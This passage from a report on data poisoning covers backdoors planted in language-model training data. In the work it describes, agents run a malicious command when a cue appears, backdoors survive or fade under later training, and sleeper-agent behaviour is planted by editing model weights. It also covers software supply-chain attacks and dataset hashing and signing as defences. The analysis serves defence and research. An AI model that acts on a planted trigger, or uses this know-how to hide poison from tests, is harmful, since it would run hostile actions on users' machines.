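| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Post-training made the backdoor more effective instead of removing it. With the natural cue, the largest model issued the command on 30.2% of prompts straight after pretraining and on 92.0% after training on example conversations, probably because it hadn't learned until then how an agent receives and answers requests. The two later stages barely changed the figure.

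Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. At the largest model size, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and clean models averaged 58.3%. The finished poisoned agents also never issued the command on a standard set of shell tasks. The clean models never issued it with or without a cue, so the poison was clearly what caused the poisoned models to issue it.

The headline figure of 92.7% needs some care, however. If a behaviour has probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries is

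1 − (1 − *p*)³²

which is already 27% when *p* is only 1%. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure, because an agent in use would meet the cue many times and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-try rate is fairer for comparisons with other studies, and at 50.9% it is still alarming. The results also come from the more effective of two kinds of poison that the researchers tried. With the other kind, the 92.7% would have been 3.2%.

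The experiment also used a large dose. Its 0.1% came to 100 million tokens, spread over roughly half a million short documents. That is about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. To get that many short documents into the corpus through comments, an attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages, given the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated.

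Smaller doses had much less effect. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, a single run of the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the inserted cue, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. Those documents held slightly more text than the 250 that had reliably planted gibberish. A run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so both figures probably reflect noise around a low rate. In five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never issued the command.

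These runs do not fit neatly with the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the inserted cue, the finished agent with 0.6 billion parameters issued the command on 0.6% of prompts, the one with 1.7 billion on 20.8%, and the one with 4 billion on 0.8%. The larger models had more clean data, as they would in practice. If the number of documents decided the outcome and larger models were more susceptible, the largest model should have had the highest rate. But each figure is from one run, and repeated runs varied widely. With the natural cue and 0.1% poison, the rates for three otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

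### Planted behaviours that faded

Other studies found that clean training removes most of what an attacker has planted. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two rival companies. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the poison did so slightly more than half the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the rate by about 20 percentage points at every model size.

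When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the smallest model shifted by 3 points and the largest by 11. Larger models trained on more text, so the same share meant about 520,000 poisoned tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. The result is consistent with the view that the amount of poison matters more than its share, at least until the effect levels off.

The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour. In the smallest model, 7.4 points of the shift caused by 0.1% poison remained, about 40% of the original effect. The two largest models kept 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15% of the original effect. With only 20 test statements for each pair of companies, shifts this small may be little more than noise.

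Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor later in training, during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned some of the examples so that the models would comply when a cue was present. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to give the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then brought that rate close to zero in all four models, with either of two common methods.

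Souly and colleagues had seen something similar with their language-switching backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. Brief training on 2,000 German questions with English answers was far more effective, and reduced it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A real developer could not easily do the same, because the researchers designed the examples to counter a behaviour they already knew about.

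### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results. Its entries for Zhang and colleagues' work are based on the summary by Souly and colleagues.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish on a cue | Example conversations, preference training | The backdoor survived |
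| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Obeying harmful requests on a cue | Standard post-training | Mostly nothing |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switching to German on a cue | German questions with English answers | Almost nothing |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Favouring a company, no cue | Conversation and safety examples | Under 15% of the shift in the two largest models |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Obeying harmful requests on a cue | Preference training for harmlessness | Almost nothing |
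| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a malicious command on a cue | Example conversations, preference training, shell tasks | 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts, depending on the cue |

The most promising explanation is that clean training removes the behaviours it contradicts. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and backdoors that made them obey such requests mostly disappeared. The backdoor that made models write gibberish after an unknown cue survived, and hardly any developer trains models not to do that. Both Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same public collection of human judgements about harmful answers. Training on this data switched off the backdoor that made models answer harmful questions but left the one that issued a malicious command almost untouched. That command appeared in response to innocent requests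 for technical help, which the collection presumably barely covers.

If this is right, post-training protects best against misbehaviour that developers already expect. But no one has tested the explanation directly, and it does not account for every result. The planted preference that Graf and colleagues studied faded even though their clean examples were not about aircraft makers or vaccines. It may have been easier to remove because it only biased the model's opinion, and because the rest of the corpus contained plenty of unpoisoned text about the same companies.

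The stage of poisoning could matter too, but the table only weakly supports the idea that a behaviour learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than one repeated throughout pretraining. Some backdoors from pretraining vanished. Souly and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors fine-tuned into some of Anthropic's Claude models persisted through standard safety training.

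The effect of model size is the hardest to explain. After later training, larger models lost more of the planted preference in one study but kept more of the malicious command in another, and Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors lasted better in larger models. The model sizes in the first two studies overlap, so a simple rule about scale cannot explain both results. Agent developers have reason to take the malicious-command result more seriously because it concerns actions rather than opinions, but it covers only three model sizes, and the largest is small by current standards. To find out which factors matter, researchers would have to put the same poisoned models through different kinds of post-training.

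The choice of measure widens the gap further. A test that counts one success in 32 tries can detect behaviour that is close to zero when averaged over single tries. For the inserted cue, the largest agent's rate is 10.5% on the 32-try test but 1.8% averaged over single tries, which would look much like the near-zero results elsewhere in the table.

Even a true zero may not mean that a backdoor is gone. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned part of the preference data, the backdoor from the earlier stage came back. With one of their two training methods, neither dose of poison had any real effect alone, but the two together did. They conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. This matters to developers who collect example conversations from one group of volunteers and ratings from another, because each dataset can pass a separate test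 while the combination is still dangerous.

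## What do attacks on open-source software teach?

Developers cannot rely on later training to remove poison, so they have good reason to keep it out of the corpus. Maintainers of open-source software have faced a similar problem for decades. They accept code from strangers, and one malicious change can reach millions of computers. Investigators also know far more about attacks on software than about attacks on training data, and have reconstructed some software attacks almost minute by minute.

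### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024 a co-maintainer who used the name Jia Tan added a backdoor, which in software means a hidden way into a computer rather than a behaviour that a model has learned. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

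| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends the project a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Two apparent users complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| June 2022 | Collin describes Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
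| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 26 February 2024 | Debian, a widely used version of Linux, takes 5.6.0 into its development edition |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, privately reports the backdoor, and Debian returns to older code |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public |

The users who complained were probably Sybil accounts, since many of their email addresses have never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. Their complaints were also unfair, because Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's changes before the first complaint arrived. Collin replied that poor health limited what he could do, and he gradually passed more of the work to Jia Tan, the one person who kept helping.

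As far as anyone can tell, that help was mostly genuine for about two years. Co-maintainers could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) explains, so Jia Tan could eventually write, approve and publish a change alone. The published release also contained a malicious file that was not in the public repository. Releases normally include a few extra files, so this one did not stand out.

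Freund found the backdoor 33 days after its release. He works on a database and is not a security analyst, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. He became curious because a program was running slowly and producing errors, and he later called the discovery accidental. The control that worked was the habit of trying new software in test editions before releasing it to everyone. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, concludes that Freund apparently caught the backdoor before anyone could use it.

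### The University of Minnesota's test patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would accept deliberately flawed patches (proposed changes to code). They used two Sybil accounts, without asking the maintainers first. According to an LWN report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches, three of which contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because they had spotted the bugs.

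The experiment came to light because the researchers wrote a paper about it. In April 2021, odd new patches from the university made the maintainers suspicious, and one of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned all submissions from the university. It had sent nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*, and developers had to review its past work. The researchers apologised on 24 April. The Linux Foundation's advisory board published its findings on 5 May, and TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux.

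Review worked here, but the sample is only three patches. If reviewers accepted 60% of such patches, they would still reject three in a row about 6% of the time. The board's report also covered patches that were submitted in good faith but contained accidental bugs.

The board's audit missed an email address that a visiting student had used to send four patches, as the university pointed out in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). If an audit can miss an address even when the contributors cooperate fully, auditors of a corpus with anonymous contributors will miss many more.

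*The TAB report on the UMN affair* lists the board's recommendations, including an internal review of the university's patches and a guide to good practice for researchers. The affair also helps to explain a weakness in the evidence on data poisoning. Carlini and colleagues and Graf and colleagues avoided a similar conflict, but their studies left live moderators untested.

### A worm in the npm registry

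npm is the largest public registry of packages for the programming language JavaScript. A package is a ready-made piece of code that other programs can include, often automatically. In September 2025 a worm, meaning a program that spreads by itself, began moving through the registry. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the campaign to one compromised package. The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, searched developers' machines for passwords and access tokens (stored codes that let software act for a user). With these it published infected versions of other packages that the same developers controlled.

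TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* credits the discovery to Socket, a company that monitors packages. On 23 September the Singapore agency reported more than 180 infected packages, while CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500. The login control failed because the registry accepted stolen tokens as if the maintainers had presented them, so the attackers did not have to spend time building a reputation. npm removed the infected packages and tightened its publishing rules, including by requiring a second proof of identity.

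### Valid records for malicious packages

A 2026 attack shows why better logins were not enough. On 4 August, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account added ChainDrop, another self-spreading worm, to three of the maintainer's repositories. One contained keyv, a package that developers had downloaded more than 600 million times in the previous month, according to the software company Elastic.

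Elastic's automated package monitor raised an alarm at about 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the infected keyv release at 11:19 UTC. By 13:20 UTC the worm had reached 433 more packages, according to the security company StepSecurity. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* gives a total of more than 1,300 affected package versions, from packages that together have 2 billion downloads a month. Those downloads are the packages' normal traffic, and the number of infected computers must have been much smaller.

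This case is unusual because the infected releases carried genuine provenance. The attackers changed the source repository and then let the project's own automated system build and publish the releases. The system correctly recorded where they came from and signed the record. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) explains that "provenance attests build integrity, not source integrity". The signed record therefore could not reveal the attack, but the monitor detected it by examining the package itself.

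A warning had come in May, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The security research group Unit 42 describes a wave of attacks that month as the first to produce malicious npm packages with this kind of valid provenance, and says the wave required no stolen credentials. The TanStack team had no alarm for unexpected releases. An outside researcher told them about the attack roughly 20 minutes after it began, according to the news site devtake.

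### What carries over to data

Collin's situation shows how overwork becomes a security problem. A maintainer with a long queue is glad to get help and has little time to check the helper. Public corpora have queues too, and Common Voice, for example, would presumably welcome anyone who offered to work through its unvalidated recordings. Nearly all such volunteers are honest, so suspecting everyone would do more harm than good. Funding maintainers would relieve some of the pressure.

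Jia Tan also showed that a record of good work proves competence but not intent. Whenever a project gives more freedom to trusted contributors, it gives attackers a reason to earn that trust. This applies to corpora such as Wikipedia, where editors gain rights over time. It hardly applies to web crawls, because someone who comments on a web page needs no standing with the corpus maintainer. Someone who buys an expired domain listed in an index dataset, for a few dollars a year, inherits the previous owner's trust without the two years of work that Jia Tan put in.

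The gap between reviewed source code and published files, which has a close counterpart in data, helped hide the XZ backdoor. Another attacker used it in October 2026. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attacker took over a developer's account and replaced the published files of a command-line tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with a program that stole secrets. People who read only the source code would have seen nothing wrong. After the XZ attack, the operating systems Arch Linux and Haiku switched to building XZ from its repository.

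Split-view poisoning exploits the same gap in index datasets. Users of processed text have a subtler problem, because text extraction changes almost every document. A difference from the original page is therefore no more suspicious than an extra file in a software release. Finding a malicious difference requires knowing exactly what the processing should have changed.

An approval rule that requires two people to agree fails if an attacker with stolen credentials can act as both. In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. They used stolen tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Dataset maintainers often publish with the same kind of token, and a worm that collects every credential on a developer's machine would presumably take those too.

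The cases also suggest that people find noisy attacks sooner than quiet ones. Worms that infected hundreds of packages were noticed within hours. The long-prepared attack on XZ lasted for weeks after release, and ended because one person investigated why a program was running slowly. Even the figure of 33 days may be too low, since the record leaves out quiet attacks that nobody has noticed. Data poisoning is more likely to be quiet, because a poisoned document can take effect without infecting anything or contacting its author.

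### Where the comparison breaks down

Freund found the XZ backdoor because he could run the program and see that something was wrong. A poisoned document has no effect until a model trains on it, and even then ordinary tests may show no symptom, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned. An expert could judge each of the Minnesota patches on its own, but a poisoned document may look like an ordinary web page and do harm only in combination with a few hundred others.

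Recall is much easier for software too. TechTarget reported that after Freund's warning, CISA urged users to return to an unaffected version of XZ Utils, such as 5.4.6. Users can check which version they have installed and replace it within minutes. A document on the web has no version number, and most developers cannot say which of their models trained on it. Deleting it from the corpus protects future models, but developers would have to retrain or repair existing ones, and people who had downloaded the old weights could keep using them.

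Still, a software recall can leave risk and damage behind. Jia Tan was already publishing xz releases when version 5.4.6 came out, so users had to trust analysts who had found no backdoor in it. Removing an infected npm package does not recover passwords that the worm has already stolen. In both software and training data, a defender who learns of an attack late has to check what else the attacker worked on.

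Data maintainers also have an advantage. A developer's machine may install a new package minutes after its release, but text can be years old by the time a model trains on it, as with the Wikipedia snapshot in Olmo 3. The delay lets model developers remove material that others have since exposed as malicious, provided they check for such reports before training.

People who poison training data also get less feedback than people who attack software. Jia Tan could test the backdoor on the actual program and fix it when errors appeared. Someone who plants text on the web does not know which filters will be applied to it, whether it will enter a corpus, or what a model will learn from it. One malicious release is enough to compromise every computer that installs it, whereas researchers have needed at least a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor during pretraining. These obstacles may partly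 explain why there are many confirmed attacks on software and few on public training data.

### When public code becomes training data

Code corpora consist of copied public repositories, so an attacker can reach the models trained on them through the sites that host open-source software. A program's code can enter a corpus even if nobody installs the program, and most of the repositories have no independent reviewer.

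In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report that the maintainers of one large code corpus checked licences and removed duplicates, machine-generated files and personal details such as passwords. The maintainers also ran an antivirus program and deleted about 59,000 files as a result, or 0.009% of the total. Such a scan takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it looks for known malware. It would miss faulty code of the kind that Poison Fountain offers to crawlers, or a well-written example with one unsafe setting, because neither contains malware.

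In 2020, Schuster, Song and colleagues showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that poisoned files could lead a code-completion model to suggest insecure options. Researchers at Microsoft and at universities in California and Virginia later developed another attack, Trojan Puzzle. BleepingComputer reported that it got past dataset-cleaning tools that search for known signs of malicious code. These studies concern older models, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current ones would fare. But they show that a corpus can pass a malware scan and still train a model to suggest insecure code.

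Malware in a training corpus is not necessarily poison. A worm is dangerous to a computer that runs it, but in training it is just one text among billions. It becomes a problem if the model learns to produce something similar in response to an ordinary request. Deleting every example could make models worse at recognising malware, a skill defenders want them to have.

Code that a site removes as malicious can easily survive elsewhere. GitHub disabled the XZ repository within hours of Freund's warning. Boehs complained in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (2024) that people could then examine the changes only in mirrors, which are copies on other sites. The Stack v2 draws on Software Heritage, which preserves public code even after it disappears from its original site. This helps historians and investigators, but it also means that deleting code from GitHub does not automatically remove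 it from a corpus.

Whether an attack ends up in training data depends on where the malicious code was. Much of the XZ backdoor was in binary files, and a crucial part was not in the repository at all, so a corpus of source code would probably have missed most of it. The ChainDrop attackers put their code in the repositories, so a copy made while it was there on 4 August would contain it.

Corpus maintainers could remove known malicious code from their datasets. The maintainers of The Stack v3, for example, could compare its version records with public lists of malicious releases and publish a corrected edition. The terms of earlier versions of The Stack required users to update their copies when the maintainers removed code at its owner's request. Similar terms for malicious code would clean up copies of the dataset, but not models already trained on them.

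### Poisoned uploads on model and dataset hubs

On a hub such as Hugging Face, anyone can publish a dataset or model for others to build on. Some malicious uploads contain ordinary malware that attacks the computer opening the file, and scanners can catch many of these. A poisoned dataset or model opens normally and shows its effect only in how the resulting model behaves. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by altering an open model to state one false fact, which hardly changed its benchmark scores. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's.

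In November 2026, Microsoft published two reports on the danger to AI agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can hijack coding agents after pretraining, for example by letting an outsider run programs on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues produced the same kind of harm by poisoning pretraining data, so agent developers have to consider both stages.

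The other report, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), found that editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model was enough to plant a hidden behaviour. This kind of attack, called model poisoning, requires no bad data. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect the edits as anomalies in the weights. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique in actual use.

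The advice in TechRadar's headline *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* is sensible but hard to follow literally, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a reviewer reads a changed line of code to work out what it does. Comparing a copy of a well-known model with the original file will reveal tampering, but this does not help when the original publisher is the attacker, as in the scenario that Pallakonda and colleagues studied. It is also unclear whether a method for spotting a few edited neurons would find a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned examples, since training usually changes weights throughout the network.

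Uploads to model hubs also build on one another, much as software packages do. Developers fine-tune a model and publish the result, which others fine-tune in turn. When keyv turned out to be infected, developers could search for it in their projects' automatically generated lists of installed packages. But a model's page names its parent model and training data only if the publisher chooses to add them, so someone who learns that a dataset was poisoned may have no way to find all the models that used it.

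## How can users check that a dataset is what its maintainers released?

Someone who downloads a public dataset often cannot tell whether parts of it have changed since its release. The simplest way to check is to compare the cryptographic hashes of the downloaded files with those of the released files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code.

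For an index dataset, the check that Carlini and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. The maintainer downloads the content *x* of each listed address and computes its hash, *H*(*x*).
2. The maintainer publishes the hash in the index, next to the address and the caption.
3. Later, a user downloads whatever the address now serves, *x*′, and computes *H*(*x*′).
4. The user keeps the item if the two hashes are equal and drops it if they differ.

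This stops split-view poisoning because someone who buys an expired domain controls *x*′ but not the published hash. The new owner would need a poisoned image with the same SHA-256 hash as the original, and there is no publicly known practical way to make one. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of attacks on image classifiers, advises against older functions such as MD5, for which an attacker may be able to produce a match. The new owner can still make an image drop out of the dataset, as can happen when a website closes.

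### Most mismatches are harmless

Websites often resize, compress and replace their images, and an exact hash cannot distinguish these changes from an attack. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions (CC3M) by comparing a 2018 copy with images downloaded from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, about 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring exact matches would therefore discard 62% of the images still available and leave a third of the original dataset.

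Nearly all of the 1.8 million changed images were probably harmless, since the researchers had searched this dataset for signs of an attack and found only a speculator's advertisements. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), an early proposal of this kind, favoured authentication partly because statistical detectors miss poison and flag clean data. A hash check detects every change, but on old web images it also flags a huge number of harmless ones.

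Many addresses also stop working. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a test of about 372 million addresses from DataComp, a project that publishes very large image lists. By April 2026, 76.1% still delivered a file.

Users can have much less success recovering web text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) describe an index of 122 million web pages and PDF documents that a crawler collected from the websites of German academic institutions between 2012 and 2025. Each document's identifier is a shortened SHA-256 hash of its text, so the download tool can check whether a user has recovered exactly the text the maintainers had. In August 2026, the researchers tried the tool on 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs. The table gives the resulting estimates for the whole collection. Two texts count as similar if at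 least 80% of the five-word sequences found in either one occur in both.

| Result | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| The file still downloads | 36% | 40% |
| The text is similar to the original | 9% | 25% |
| The text matches exactly | 5% | 8% |

Much of the loss is due to age. Only 19% of the web pages from February 2013 could still be downloaded, compared with 75% of those from June 2025.

Maintainers can avoid false alarms caused by processing if they hash each file as it arrives, before any processing. More than half of the PDFs that downloaded were identical to the archived files, but only 36% of those produced the archived text, because the text-recognition software does not give the same output every time. A hash of the PDF itself would have matched for 23% of the records instead of 8%.

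### Looser fingerprints and full copies

A perceptual hash would keep many of the harmless items that a stricter fingerprint would reject. It gives similar images similar fingerprints, so resizing a photograph hardly changes its hash. The maintainers of COYO-700M publish a perceptual hash for every image. This works well against accidental changes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a poisoned image to fool it. Perceptual hashes are meant to ignore small alterations, and tools such as Nightshade rely on small alterations to poison images.

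Maintainers could instead publish the content itself. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset with its own archive of every picture, so its users do not depend on other people's websites. This is easier when the pictures are in the public domain. Idahl and colleagues release only an index because European law leaves it unclear whether they may share the texts. They may, however, give named researchers temporary access to check their results. Copyright uncertainty thus pushes maintainers towards releasing an index, which is the easiest kind of dataset to change after release.

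### Published hashes often go unchecked

Six datasets gained image hashes after the warning from Carlini and colleagues, but practice still varies widely. Most of the table's entries come from their paper, and the entry for CommonPool, DataComp's list of 12.8 billion images, comes from *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

| Dataset | What the maintainers publish | Does it reveal a swapped image? |
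|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hash of each image | Yes, if the user checks it |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash of each image | Not reliably against an attacker |
| LAION-5B, before the warning | Hash of each address and caption | No, because neither of them changes |
| CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, after the warning | SHA-256 hash of each image | Yes, if the user checks it |
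| CommonPool | Hash of each image | Yes, if it is cryptographic and the user checks it |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all from 2023 | No hash | No |

Users often do not check a dataset's hashes, even when it has them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of PubFig and FaceScrub, which both had hashes before the warning. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig required the user to run a separate program.

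They also added a checking option to the popular download tool img2dataset, but it is off by default. The tool's PyPI page suggests the option for people who "want to be extra safe", and its example uses MD5. The page also warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Leaving the check off is understandable if it would reject most of an old dataset, but then the maintainers' hashes protect almost nobody. The tool also records a SHA-256 hash of every file it downloads. These hashes cannot protect the first download, but a team can use them later to confirm that two people trained on the same images.

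Hashes that maintainers add years after release can also miss earlier changes. Carlini and colleagues had no original image files for LAION-400M, but they inferred from numerical summaries of the images that 175 million had changed within months of the dataset's release. The hashes now available for this dataset were presumably computed from a later download. Users can detect any change since that download, but an image swapped before it would pass the check.

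### Signatures

A list of hashes is useful only if the list is genuine. Someone who breaks into a maintainer's account could replace both an image's address and its hash. A digital signature makes this harder. The maintainer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the list, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this list, but not that the signer examined the content or that only the maintainer has the key.

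*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing a whole release. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list, so one signature can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign everything, so the unsigned files stay open to tampering. An index dataset without image hashes has a similar gap, because a signature on it would remain valid even if every listed domain changed owners.

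Signing billions of items one by one would be slow, but a Merkle tree lets one signature cover them all. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies this method to a collection of sound recordings. In simplified form, the maintainer joins each item's identifier, its label *y* and the hash *h* of its file, and hashes the result:

ℓ = SHA-256(id ‖ *y* ‖ *h*)

The maintainer then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code, the root, is left. Changing any label changes the root, so the maintainer only needs to sign the root. A user can check one of *N* items against it with about log₂ *N* further hashes. For the 5.5 billion entries in Re-LAION-5B, that is 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. Checking single items is essential for an old index, because a user who can no longer download every image cannot recompute the root from the images.

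### Transparency logs

A valid signature does not show that everyone received the same dataset. A dishonest maintainer, or someone who stole the maintainer's key, could sign a clean version for the public and a poisoned one for a particular company. A transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not delete from, makes this much harder to hide. Website operators already use such logs to spot false security certificates for their domains. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar log for the addresses, captions and hashes of web datasets.

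Sigstore is a free system for signing software and recording the signatures in a public log. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes how to check such a signature. The user confirms that the certificate is valid and belongs to the expected publisher, verifies the signature against the file's hash, and obtains proof from the log that the signature was recorded.

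A log entry proves that the signature was public, but not that the file is safe. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file, but not which site distributed it. Someone also has to check the log to find a false entry. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, found that participants valued the ability to audit signatures, but six reported constraints related to the log. Only one mentioned the burden of monitoring it, which might mean that monitoring is easy or that few people do it.

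AI companies have mostly applied these tools to models. NVIDIA signs each version of the models on its NGC hub. *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, reports that Google's Kaggle hub has adopted the same format. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signing datasets as a future goal. The format that Maruseac and colleagues published two months later allows it, but its publication does not show how many dataset maintainers use it. IBM signs some of its Granite models, but to check the signatures, users must install a program and state which signer they expect, so people who skipped hash checks will probably skip this too.

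### Records of how a dataset was built

In software, a build record shows how a file was produced, which a signature alone does not. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record identifies the system that built the software and includes the instructions, the settings, and hashes of the other components used. The main framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which defines levels of protection for the build process and, since version 1.2, for the source code. SLSA does not cover code quality or guard against a producer who intends harm.

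The TanStack attack of May 2026, in which malicious packages carried valid provenance, shows what a build record can prove. SLSA (2026) analyzed the attack and concluded that the packages did not meet Level 3, the highest level for builds, although several reports said they did. At Level 2, a hosted system builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot affect one another or reach the signing credentials. TanStack's system did not meet this requirement. The attackers ran their own code inside it and signed with the project's real identity, so the record correctly named the project and the build process. A Level 3 system would have blocked this attack, but it would not make malicious source code safe, as the ChainDrop case shows.

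According to the analysis, both build runs that published the malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. The build records did not include these failures.

A similar record for a dataset would list the crawl, the extraction software, the filters and their settings. Users could use it to detect a file that did not come from the stated process, but not poison that was already on a crawled page, because the process would have handled that page correctly.

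SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which other people repeat the build from the same source and compare the results. This works best when the same input always gives the same output. Anyone who rebuilt the German collection would have to find a malicious change among millions of meaningless ones that the text-recognition software introduced. Maintainers could make rebuilding practical by choosing software that gives the same output each time, or by publishing the output of the steps that don't.

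### Descriptions, credentials and lineage

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A description can list the files, their columns, the licence and a hash of each file, so a program can detect missing information or a changed file. But the publisher writes the description or lets a website generate it, and even a complete description can be wrong about where the data came from.

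Content credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, apply to single images, recordings and videos. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. A valid credential proves which key signed the record and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that a caption is true, and many authentic images have no credential. Downloading can also create a mismatch. For example, the tool img2dataset resizes images to 256 pixels and saves new copies by default, according to PyPI, and these copies would no longer match a credential for the original. A maintainer who wants to use credentials therefore has to check them before resizing the images.

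Lineage records connect a model to its sources. Software developers use two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, to list the components of a product. If a component turns out to be dangerous, users can look up which products contain it. CycloneDX has a version for models and datasets and is now a formal standard, ECMA-424, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes. However, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that neither format shows who introduced a change or whether anyone reviewed it.

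The entries may also be wrong, and neither format gives users a cryptographic way to verify a model's lineage, according to Sharif. Sharif has proposed, in an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that is not a standard, that developers sign a statement at every stage from training data to the model's output, with each statement referring to the one before. The statements would prove which datasets a developer claimed to have used and make that claim hard to change later, but they could not prove that the developer had used no other data.

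### How complete are the records?

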